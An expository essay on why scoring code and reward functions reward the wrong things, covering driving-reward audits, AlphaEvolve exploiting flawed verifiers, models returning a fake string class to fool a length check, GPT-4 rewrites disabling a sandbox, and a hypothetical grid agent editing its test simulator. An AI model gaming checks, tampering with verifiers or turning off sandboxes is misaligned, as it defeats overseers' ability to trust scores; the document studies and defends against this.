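Whether any candidate can pass remains undecidable even if the verifier always halts. For example, `f` can run `P` for only as many steps as the candidate has characters and return True if `P` has finished by then. Every call ends promptly, but a passing candidate exists if and only if `P` eventually finishes. A fixed limit of $t$ steps makes the question decidable, because a program can read at most $t$ characters of the candidate in that time, which leaves a finite number of cases to try. That number grows exponentially with $t$.

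### What a reader can still find out

These results rule out a procedure that works for every verifier, but people usually have to assess just one. The simplest check is to run it on a candidate they care about, which shows its verdict on that candidate only.

They can also search a limited range for candidates that should fail. When Schuster and colleagues add a puzzle to their collection, an automatic step tries trivial answers such as small integers and common strings. This search would catch the reprinted factoring puzzle, which accepts 1, and a similar one would catch the sorting verifier that accepts an empty list. A search that finds nothing rules out only the candidates it tried.

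A restricted language allows stronger conclusions. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. A program can determine whether the machine accepts any input by checking whether any path from the starting state leads to an accepting one. A program can also decide whether two such machines accept the same inputs. However, these machines can express much less than a full programming language can. None of them can check that two lists of unlimited length contain the same items, because that requires counting without a limit. An author who needs a full programming language can still try to prove a particular fact about a particular verifier, as Henniger and colleagues required for their specifications. There is no guarantee of finding a proof, but a proof covers infinitely many candidates.

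Someone who knows what the author wanted also has to judge whether the accepted candidates match it. Human reviewers are slow and make mistakes, but they can apply this knowledge directly.

### Reading the rewards of self-driving cars

In reinforcement learning for driving, a reward function usually gives a number at every time step, and the training algorithm tries to maximise the total over the trip. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks for such functions and applied them to 19 published papers, ten of them in detail. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a real problem with the reward function, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

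| Check | What the reviewer looks for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of its outcome | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Preference order | A higher total for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 functions |
| Risk tolerance | More risk than people would accept | 9 of 9 functions |
| Loopholes | A bad habit of the trained system that earns reward | One case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
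| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no effect on the total | No count |
| Redundancy | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Authors who adjusted the reward until the behaviour looked right | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Parts of the problem that the paper leaves out | 9 of 10 papers |

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, assuming that everyone would prefer the parked car. They reconstructed one reward function from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In their reconstruction, the function gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway earned 501 points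 and staying parked earned none.

The two functions that passed this test failed the next one, which asks how much risk of a crash a reward function tolerates. A 2018 paper on crossing intersections, by Isele and colleagues, used a simple reward: −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision, and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a car which never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. The totals are then:

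- crossing safely: $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$
- staying put: $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$
- crashing halfway: $-10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$

The order is right. The implied risk tolerance is the success rate $p$ at which attempting the crossing is worth exactly as much as staying put:

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

Under this reward, a car scores higher by driving than by waiting if it gets across more than 83.5% of the time. At that threshold, it crashes about once for every five safe crossings, or once every 0.11 kilometres, since each crossing is about 20 metres long.

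The time limit strongly affects this result, but it is not part of the reward formula, so someone reading only the three reward terms could not see its effect. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when other objects blocked the car's view. With that limit and the same four-second crossing, staying put would lose 3 points instead of 1, and the break-even success rate would fall to about 65%, or roughly two safe crossings per crash.

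Even the strictest of the nine functions would have given a favorable score to a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game and was never meant to meet road standards.

One argument for these low penalties is that a learning system that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty for crashing is too high. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They studied the reward functions and did not measure how the trained systems drove.

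Every flaw these calculations reveal follows from a few terms and a time limit. The penalty of −10 is lenient, but only the arithmetic shows this, because −10 looks severe next to a reward of 1. Most readers of the papers could not have done the arithmetic, because nine of the ten papers examined in detail left out part of the problem. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the authors.

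### Experts and a reward of four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward function for a small grid world. An agent moves between food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 time steps as possible not hungry.

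The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the participants submitted numbers that failed to encode the task, meaning the best behaviour under their reward did worse than it should in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half worked when they were in opposite corners.

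One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The ranking looks reasonable, but the best an agent can do under these numbers is stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 per step without risking thirst on the way to the food. Booth and colleagues trace the mistake to a habit of judging how good each condition is in itself. In the participants' remarks, 83% did this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

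Participants could also train agents and watch the results, and nearly all of them revised their numbers at least once. This introduced a second problem, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting, where a reward function suits one learning algorithm or setting but works badly with others. Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In separate computer experiments with 5,196 reward functions, the ranking of the functions under one setting was a poor predictor of their ranking under another. One of the settings varied was the discount factor, which controls how much a learner values later rewards. When Booth and colleagues lowered it from 0.99 to 0.8, one function went from among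 the worst performers to among the best.

The study used a single toy problem and gave participants, who were mostly students, an hour. They were also competing to train the best agent, and a reward that helps an agent learn quickly may not describe the task accurately. Still, four numbers are about as short as scoring code gets, and the people who wrote them often mispredicted what they rewarded. Trial and error is also common outside the laboratory. In a separate survey, 22 of 24 practitioners had used it for their most recent reward function.

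### Audits since then

Both studies predate the large-scale use of scoring code to train language models, and inspection tools have improved slowly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive way to validate a reward function other than the eight manual checks, and it describes searching by hand for unintentionally rewarded behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the comparison of crashing and staying parked into a general measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match a person's.

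*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training organisations of AI agents, illustrates how much an inspection before training can miss. The developers audited their training environments, which include the tasks and tools as well as the scoring code, before the run. They kept auditing during the run, using records of what the agents did, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some of the problems were in published environments, including one whose feedback revealed the names of hidden tests. According to the report, the real test of the environments was having increasingly capable agents try to maximise the reward.

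### A preference for goblins

A reviewer has much less to read in a reward model than in scoring code. In late 2025, users of ChatGPT complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. Its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found the cause only after several more months and further model releases.

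OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The personality's instructions called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, and the published extract doesn't mention goblins or any other creature. During training, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the personality. Its investigators compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward gave higher scores to the outputs with the creatures.

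OpenAI had been rewarding creature metaphors without knowing it. It refers to the scorer only as a "reward signal", while *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) calls it a reward model. If a programmer had added a line of code that gave extra points for the word "goblin", a text search would have found it in seconds. Instead, the investigators had to notice the habit in the model's behaviour first and then test the scorer for that preference.

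Their method resembles the second of Knox and colleagues' checks, since both compare the scores of two outputs that differ in a known way. Knox and colleagues suggest using their checks on learned rewards. The comparison works on any scorer that someone can run, but someone has to think of what to test, and few people would have thought to test for goblins in advance. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same habit.

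### When the scoring code is too long to read

The contrast with reward models is greatest for short programs. The scoring code for an AI agent may involve a simulated customer, a database, a logging library and a program that stores the results, each written by different people. Although the code is all text, hardly anyone reads all of it, and in practice its scores can be as hard to predict as a neural network's.

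*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) gives good evidence for this objection. One of the two leaderboards in the study, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), tests agents on changing flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine language models inside two surrounding programs, one written for the benchmark and the other, the Generalist, meant for many kinds of task. The Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower on tasks that involved the booking database.

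The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one, but only if the conversation formally ends. The Generalist often sent the simulated customer a closing message and quit. The customer usually didn't reply with the signal that ends a conversation, so the comparison never ran and the program stored a score of zero. HAL had graded 98% of the other program's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap between the two programs.

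Much of that gain came from tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. However, 23 of the ungraded conversations contained a booking change the task required, and HAL had recorded them as failures. A reviewer who read the function that compares databases would have found it correct and predicted a pass. The score of zero came from other code, which determined whether that function ran.

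The other leaderboard, τ²-bench, lets people rescore old recordings with newer grading code. The rescoring program identified one type of recording by a single agent name. Four files used a closely related name, so the program rebuilt the simulation without some of the tools it needed. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program reported the new scores without an error.

Liu argues that reviewers checking any one component would probably have missed these faults, because each component was sensible by itself. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such faults are, but Liu expects more faults like these because other agent benchmarks combine parts in similar ways.

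This objection considerably weakens the case for scoring code, but a difference from reward models remains. Liu found the faults in a few days, without running any agent, by using public files to recompute scores from the underlying records. The HAL team then reproduced the faults that concerned its leaderboard. In each case Liu could identify the rule that produced the wrong number, and a programmer could change it. OpenAI established that its reward favoured goblins, but it responded by removing the whole reward signal and filtering the training data.

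Liu also suggests publishing with every score the share of conversations that were graded, an easy safeguard that does not depend on anyone reading the code. Readers who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known that the Generalist's result was unreliable.

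## How scoring code comes to accept wrong answers

The faults that Liu found made the agents on a leaderboard look worse than they were. The opposite error, giving a wrong answer a high score, does more harm when a solver is searching for high scores, because the search moves towards those wrong answers. This can happen because the code checks a simplified version of the condition its author intended, because a candidate arrives in a form the author did not plan for, or because a candidate interferes with the program that scores it.

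### A curve checked at 100 points

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was verifiers that checked only a limited number of points on a curve or shape when the condition had to hold at every point.

The clearest case concerns triangles in graphs. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of points. Its edge density is the share of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find, for each edge density, the lowest triangle density a very large graph can have. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already found the answer, which is a curve, and the researchers wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could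 rediscover it.

AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 lists of numbers, each describing a graph. The scorer plotted the two densities of each graph as a point, connected neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better. AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a correct answer.

The mistake was joining the points with straight lines. Razborov's curve has stretches that bulge upward, and a straight line between two points on such a stretch passes below it. For example, a graph whose vertices are split into two equal groups, with every pair from different groups joined, has an edge density of about 1/2 and no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between the two, at an edge density of 7/12, the straight line is at 1/9, or about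 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119, so the scorer was giving credit for graphs that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

The repair uses two facts about graphs. Removing edges never creates a triangle, and in a graph with $n$ points, adding one edge creates at most $n-2$ triangles. Raising the edge density from $\rho$ to $\rho'$ takes $(\rho'-\rho)\,n(n-1)/2$ new edges, and there are $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples, so the triangle density rises by at most $3(\rho'-\rho)$. If $C(\rho)$ is the lowest possible triangle density, then

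$$C(\rho) \le C(\rho') \le C(\rho) + 3(\rho' - \rho) \quad \text{for } \rho \le \rho'.$$

Each graph therefore sets an upper limit on the curve at every other edge density. At lower densities the limit is the graph's own triangle density, and at higher densities it rises from there with a slope of 3. The new scorer takes the lowest limit at each density and measures the area under those limits. For the two graphs above, the lowest limit at 7/12 is 2/9, or about 0.222, far above the true minimum. AlphaEvolve can improve the score there only by supplying a graph with about that edge density and few triangles. With this scorer, it converged on the correct curve.

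The new scorer is still approximate and may undervalue a set of graphs, but it can never give one a better score than the true curve allows.

### Integrals, sofas and rounding

A one-sided limit of this kind is not always available. In the first problem the researchers tried, AlphaEvolve could submit any mathematical function, and the scorer estimated integrals of that function numerically. Numerical integration samples a function at points and relies on the function behaving reasonably between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score. The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would accept only bounded step functions with fixed-width steps, which had worked well on related problems. The integral of a step function is a simple sum, so the scorer would have almost nothing to estimate.

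Another problem asks for the largest solid object, or "sofa", that can move through a corridor with two bends. A scorer that checks the object's position only at intervals could miss it cutting through a wall between checks. The researchers made each movement very small and counted only the parts of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. AlphaEvolve's best sofa has an estimated volume of 1.84 and a guaranteed volume of 1.81, which is still larger than the estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

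Rounding causes a similar problem. Python normally stores a decimal number to about 16 significant digits, so `1e16 + 1 == 1e16` is True. A verifier that checks for a number that stays the same when 1 is added to it should accept nothing, but it accepts ten quadrillion. Exact arithmetic, which stores a fraction as a pair of whole numbers, avoids this but is slower. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast, "leaky" verifier that used ordinary decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, about points that lie on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts, so that a program could check exactly whether a point was on a line. This restriction excluded some legitimate arrangements.

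Another option is to search with a rough scorer and check the results with a better one. The researchers did this for a problem about polynomials, sampling fewer points during the search and more afterwards. The second check protects the published result from the rough scorer's errors, but a search may still spend its whole run on candidates that fail that check.

A finite list of test cases is also an approximation when the goal is a program that works on every case. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked for a method that works on a square grid of any size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes but performed inconsistently on the others.

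*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* describes a search for a ranking function, which measures how complicated a geometric singularity is and should decrease as a fixed procedure simplifies the singularity. One evolved function made no errors on 71 test singularities. After a counterexample to a conjecture about that function was found, the test set was expanded to 100 singularities, including the counterexamples found. A new search then produced a function that made no errors on the larger set, though it could still fail on singularities outside that set.

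Choosing test cases at random makes it harder for a program to exploit features of a particular list of cases. The scorer in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) typically relabels each test problem several times at random and keeps the worst score, or one close to it. Relabelling the points of a graph does not change the mathematical problem, so a program that does well only under one labelling has not solved it.

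### An accuracy of 1,000%

In one task of the STOP experiment, a candidate program had to predict a label of 0 or 1 for each string of bits in a test set. Zelikman and colleagues at first calculated its accuracy with one line of NumPy, a Python library for working with arrays of numbers:

```
acc = np.sum(y_hat == y) / n_test
```

Here `y_hat` holds the predictions, `y` the correct labels and `n_test` the number of labels. If both arrays are rows of 20 numbers, NumPy compares each prediction with the label in the same position. There can be at most 20 matches, so the accuracy cannot exceed 100%. But some generated code returned its predictions in an array of a different shape, and the scorer reported an accuracy of over 1,000%.

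Zelikman and colleagues do not specify the shape, but a column in place of a row would have this effect. When NumPy compares a column of 20 predictions with a row of 20 labels, it compares every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons. Suppose ten labels are 0 and ten are 1. Each prediction then matches ten labels, whether it is 0 or 1. The 20 predictions produce 200 matches, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 10, or 1,000%. If 12 of the labels were 1, a column of twenty 1s would score 1,200%.

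With balanced labels, a program that always predicts 1 would get the same score as one that had learned the rule perfectly. NumPy gives no warning, because comparing every element of a column with every element of a row is a deliberate feature that programmers often use.

The scoring code for this task in the paper's appendix flattens both arrays into single rows before comparing them, so it calculates the correct accuracy for a column of predictions. The appendix's scorer for an easier version of the task still compares the arrays without flattening them.

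An author can instead reject anything other than a row of exactly 20 zeros and ones. This rule is easier to reason about, but it also rejects legitimate answers returned as a column. Bérczi takes the stricter approach with malformed outputs. He recommends treating the scoring code as "immutable mathematics", because changing it changes the meaning of the experiment. He ran about ten experiments on each problem, lasting from a few hours to two days, and closed loopholes between runs.

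A range check would also have caught the error. STOP's formal definition requires a bounded utility, and the paper's theoretical appendix sets the bounds at 0 and 1, but the line of code did not enforce them. But a range check catches only impossible scores. The triangle scorer's mistake was noticed because Razborov had already found the true curve, and on an unsolved problem the same mistake could have been taken for a discovery.

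An unexpected result may also be correct, and an author who assumes that the scorer is faulty can miss it. In another AlphaEvolve experiment, the researchers thought they knew exactly which constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true, and set up a search to confirm this. AlphaEvolve could not rule out as many other constants as they expected. When they examined its polynomials, they found that the scorer was right and that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities.

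### Candidates that interfere with the scoring

A candidate program may have access to more than the author meant to provide. In early runs of the search for ranking functions, a candidate could read the number of "exceptional divisors", by-products that build up as the procedure runs. A program could use this number as a clock and produce a steadily falling value without measuring the singularity at all. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* reports closing this loophole by giving the candidate only a fixed list of measurements of the current state and testing that the candidate always gave the same output for the same input.

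In one AlphaEvolve experiment, a language model leaked the answer. Candidate programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and could put simple questions to a cheap model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The search found phrasings that led the model to mention the formula in its reply. The researchers then allowed only "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This seemed to work better, although the model often answered incorrectly.

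Candidates can even change what the verifier's operations do. To measure how often this happens, researchers gave about 80 open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) ten attempts at each of 250 puzzles in the *Programming Puzzles* format. The model had to write a function whose result would satisfy the verifier, and the function and verifier ran in the same Python program. The instructions asked for a correct and efficient solution.

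One puzzle asked for a three-character string that occurs more than eight times among the digits of $8^{2888}$. The verifier counted how often the candidate `s` occurred and checked its length with `len(s) == 3`. One model returned the single character "8" as an instance of a custom string class whose length method always returns 3. Python's `len` calls that method, so the verifier returned True.

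Most of the models hardly ever did this, and 10 to 15 models accounted for nearly all the cases. Reasoning variants, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did it 2.0 to 22.8 times as often as non-reasoning models from the same family, with a median of about 3.5.

The highest ratio is fragile because it compares 114 cases from a reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4 with only 5 from the ordinary version, out of 2,500 attempts each. Some pairs, such as DeepSeek's V3.1 and R1, are separate models that differ in more than their use of reasoning. The researchers counted cases with a program that searches the code of each answer for suspicious patterns. The program classified 96 hand-labelled examples correctly, but the researchers had also used hand-labelled examples to refine it, so its error rate on new answers is less certain.

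The conditions may also have raised the numbers. A small fraction of the puzzles had no correct solution, and the models had little room to point this out because they had to reply only in code. Still, the difference was in the same direction in every family, and the non-reasoning models faced the same puzzles and instructions.

### Keeping the candidate away from the verifier

The simplest defence is to check the candidate's type, but the usual Python check, `isinstance(s, str)`, would accept the fake three-character string, because Python treats a custom type built on strings as a kind of string. The stricter check `type(s) is str` would reject it. If the candidate is a list, the check also has to cover every item in it. If the candidate's own code has already run in the same process, it may have altered the functions that the check uses.

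A safer design runs the candidate and the verifier in separate processes and passes only plain data between them. The candidate's process writes its answer as text in a format such as JSON, which can represent little more than text, numbers, lists and labelled values. A second process, which has never run any of the candidate's code, reads the text and applies the verifier. The fake string then arrives as an ordinary "8", with a length of 1, and fails. Any changes the candidate made to Python affect only its own process.

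Plain data can still be wrong. A column of predictions would arrive intact as a list of 20 one-item lists, so the scorer would still need to check its shape. By default, Python's JSON reader also accepts the special value NaN ("not a number"). Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is False, so a verifier that rejects an answer if its error is above a limit would accept NaN, while one that accepts an answer only if its error is below the limit would reject it.

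The solver must not be able to change the separation. In one STOP experiment, Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a program containing a setting that was supposed to keep generated code in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted programs. Of 10,000 rewrites, 0.42% contained text that would turn off the sandbox or run code directly. Where a comment in the code included a reason, it was efficiency or something similar. When the original program included a warning not to change the setting, the rate was 0.46%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Zelikman and colleagues searched the text of these programs but did not run them.

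None of this helps with trivial answers, such as the empty list, which passes a verifier that checks only the order of a list. Before the search begins, an author can test the verifier on some trivial answers, as Schuster and colleagues do with new puzzles. A copy of the input is another answer to try. Sometimes it is better to change the score. In a search for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about graphs, the AlphaEvolve researchers added a penalty for functions that were close to constant, because constant functions always make the two sides equal and the search could easily have settled on them.

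In another problem, the researchers wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. Moving corners very close together would make the differences in distance tiny without making the distances equal, so they divided the error by the square of the shortest side to remove the benefit of crowding the corners. Neither search found a counterexample, but the researchers didn't mistake a trivial answer for one either.

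### Errors in the text and errors in the run

To classify an error, the author can give the wrong answer to the same scoring code again, this time as plain data in a fresh process. If the answer still gets a high score, the author has to change the text of the code. If it fails, the text was adequate and the author has to change how the code runs. By this test, the straight lines in the triangle scorer and the column of predictions are errors in the text, and the fake string is an error in how the code runs.

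When one array is a column, the accuracy line makes every working copy of NumPy do something other than compare the predictions and labels one pair at a time. A programmer might call this only a bug, since that comparison is what she meant, but NumPy is correctly running the line she wrote.

Rounding errors are harder to classify. The comparison `1e16 + 1 == 1e16` is True on any ordinary computer, so by the test the error is in the code's text, even though it looks like correct mathematics. Someone who treats the mathematical formula as the specification, and the code as a way of carrying it out, would blame the execution instead.

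The distinction matters to anyone who approves scoring code by reading it. A careful reader could have noticed that straight lines can pass below a bulging curve. Rereading `len(s) == 3` would not reveal a fault, because it is exactly the check the author wanted. To find it, the reader also has to know what kinds of object can reach the verifier and what else runs in the same process. Both kinds of error differ from choosing the wrong objective, which is a mistake even when the computer carries out that objective perfectly.

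This distinction doesn't affect a search, which keeps whatever gets the highest score. In the triangle experiment, the researchers deliberately told AlphaEvolve only to find 100 lists of numbers, without mentioning graphs. It had no information to distinguish a better set of graphs from a better way of exploiting the straight lines, since both lowered the area.

STOP shows how selection can produce rule-breaking even when it isn't any program's goal. Zelikman and colleagues limited how often a program could call the language model and the scoring function, but at first did not strictly enforce the limits. Most generated programs initially stayed within the limits, but those that exceeded them performed better, so the system selected those programs as improvements.

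Searches also test far more candidates than people do. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each program it writes is itself a search that can examine millions of candidates. If a scorer overrates one candidate in a million, the scorer's author has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the error by testing 1,000 random candidates. A search that tests ten million random candidates would find about ten overrated ones, and would rank them at the top if the error was large enough. A guided search would probably find more, because it tests candidates similar to those that have already scored well.

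A language model that proposes candidates can do better than this, since it can often infer what the author wanted. Most of the 80 models almost never tampered with the verifier, even on puzzles they could not solve. But a low rate of tampering offers limited protection when a separate program chooses among the proposals by score. GPT-4 bypassed the sandbox at a rate of roughly one in 240. If proposals break a rule at that rate, and breaking it raises the score, a search through several thousand proposals will probably find one that breaks the rule and keep it.

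## Why an exact score can still state the wrong goal

Scoring code can produce scores that differ from what its author wanted, even when it checks exactly what it appears to check and no candidate can interfere with it. This is a failure of fidelity, and also of outer alignment when a system trains on the scores or searches for high ones.

### An argument from limited inputs

A short argument suggests that such failures are common:

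1. Scoring code returns the same score whenever its inputs are the same.
2. What the author wants often depends on facts that are not among those inputs.
3. So two results can get the same score even though the author would value them differently.

The robot hand that hovered between a camera and an object is an example of this. If a grasping hand and a hovering hand produce the same image, no scoring function that uses only the image can distinguish them, however carefully someone writes it.

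The claim about equal inputs is true of any program without randomness, as long as "inputs" covers everything the program reads, including files, the clock and web pages. The claim about missing facts is true of only some tasks. For example, whether one number divides another depends only on the two numbers, and a mathematician who wants any valid proof of a stated theorem loses nothing by relying on a proof checker. But if she wants a proof that teaches her something, its value depends on what she already knows, which the checker doesn't read.

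An exact score is more likely to state the wrong goal in practical tasks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes earn it an excellent score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

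*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in what a reward measures from gaps in the environment that let an agent bypass the task. The boundary is fuzzy, it adds, because rewards and environments specify a task together. The grid has both problems. Making the simulator read-only would stop the agent from editing it, but the outage count would still reward looser thresholds.

### Adding the missing inputs

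A designer can often fix this kind of failure by letting the scoring code read more information. If the grid's scoring code also read the thresholds, it could penalize any change to them. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can typically patch any particular failure once someone has identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Some missing facts are also harder to supply than a threshold. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the missing context into a resolvable part, which someone could provide, and a subjective part, which has no fixed value because it depends on who is judging. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the target output, the share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that the prompt removes is

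$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}, \qquad 1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output in bits, $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits the prompt removes, and $\delta_r$ and $\delta_u$ are the resolvable and subjective shares of what remains. Suppose eight outputs are equally likely, so $H(Y)$ is three bits. The prompt settles one bit, a company style guide would settle another, and the last depends on the reader's taste. Then $R^*$ is 1/3. Supplying the style guide raises it to 2/3, and no other document can raise it further.

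Majumdar concludes that a perfect verifier is impossible when its inputs don't determine which outputs are acceptable. A deterministic verifier that receives only the prompt and the output has one accepted set for each prompt. If two evaluators would accept different sets for the same prompt, the verifier must be wrong for at least one of them. Having many acceptable outputs is not itself a problem, because a verifier can accept them all.

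The formal version assumes only that $\delta_u > 0$, which is not quite enough. Suppose two people would both accept either "hi" or "hello", but one always writes "hi" and the other always writes "hello". The target output depends on the person, so $\delta_u$ is positive, yet a verifier that accepts both greetings is never wrong. The result holds only if the set of acceptable outputs varies between people. With that condition, it follows almost immediately and restates the argument from limited inputs more compactly.

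An author can sometimes remove the subjective part by naming one judge. If only her own opinion counts, that opinion is a fact the program could get by asking her about each candidate. But then she has to judge every candidate, which is the work the scoring code was supposed to save. Other facts aren't available when the code runs. A change to the grid's software might make next year's repairs harder, and that matters today, but no program can measure it yet. New inputs also give the solver new things to influence. If the code penalizes changes to the thresholds, an agent could recalibrate the sensors instead.

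### When a higher score means a worse result

Giving unequal results the same score does limited harm, since the solver may still find the better one by chance. A score that rises while the real value falls is worse. Skalse and co-workers defined this problem precisely in 2022, in reinforcement learning terms. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every situation, possibly with some randomness. Its return is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. The true reward function represents what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward function the system optimizes.

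Consider two policies with these returns:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 6 |

A training algorithm that moves from A to B gains 2 points of proxy return and loses 4 points of true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains any such pair:

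$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

$J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns under the two reward functions. Ties don't count, so a proxy may score two policies equally even when one is better.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth 2 points to the owner.

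Ignoring differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. Roughly, an author can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any one detail she includes.

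### Almost every proxy is hackable

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, which gives it eight policies. If it can also clean a room with some probability, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, has a return of 0.5 on both. The second policy is worse for the owner but has the higher proxy return.

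Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If a set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions can be unhackable on it only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and all policies with nearly the same action probabilities.

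The proof relies on a policy's return being linear in its "visit counts", which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these counts. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. For example, if the robot cleans the attic 1 percentage point more often and the kitchen 2 points less often, the proxy return rises by 0.01 and the true return falls by 0.01.

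The theorem assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two. It also assumes that the reward depends on the current step, not on the whole history. It makes no assumption about how actions change the state. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets.

A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so the theorem also applies to a verifier that scores single answers, provided that training can shift those probabilities in any direction. The verifier is then unhackable only if the author considers all passing answers equally good and all failing answers equally bad. Suppose she values a short valid proof at 1, a long valid proof at 0.9 and an invalid proof at 0:

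| What the model writes | Pass rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| A short valid proof 95% of the time, otherwise an invalid one | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Always a long valid proof | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A proof checker scores the second model higher, so the checker is hackable by this definition, although the author would lose only 0.05 and might not mind much.

### The exception for finite sets

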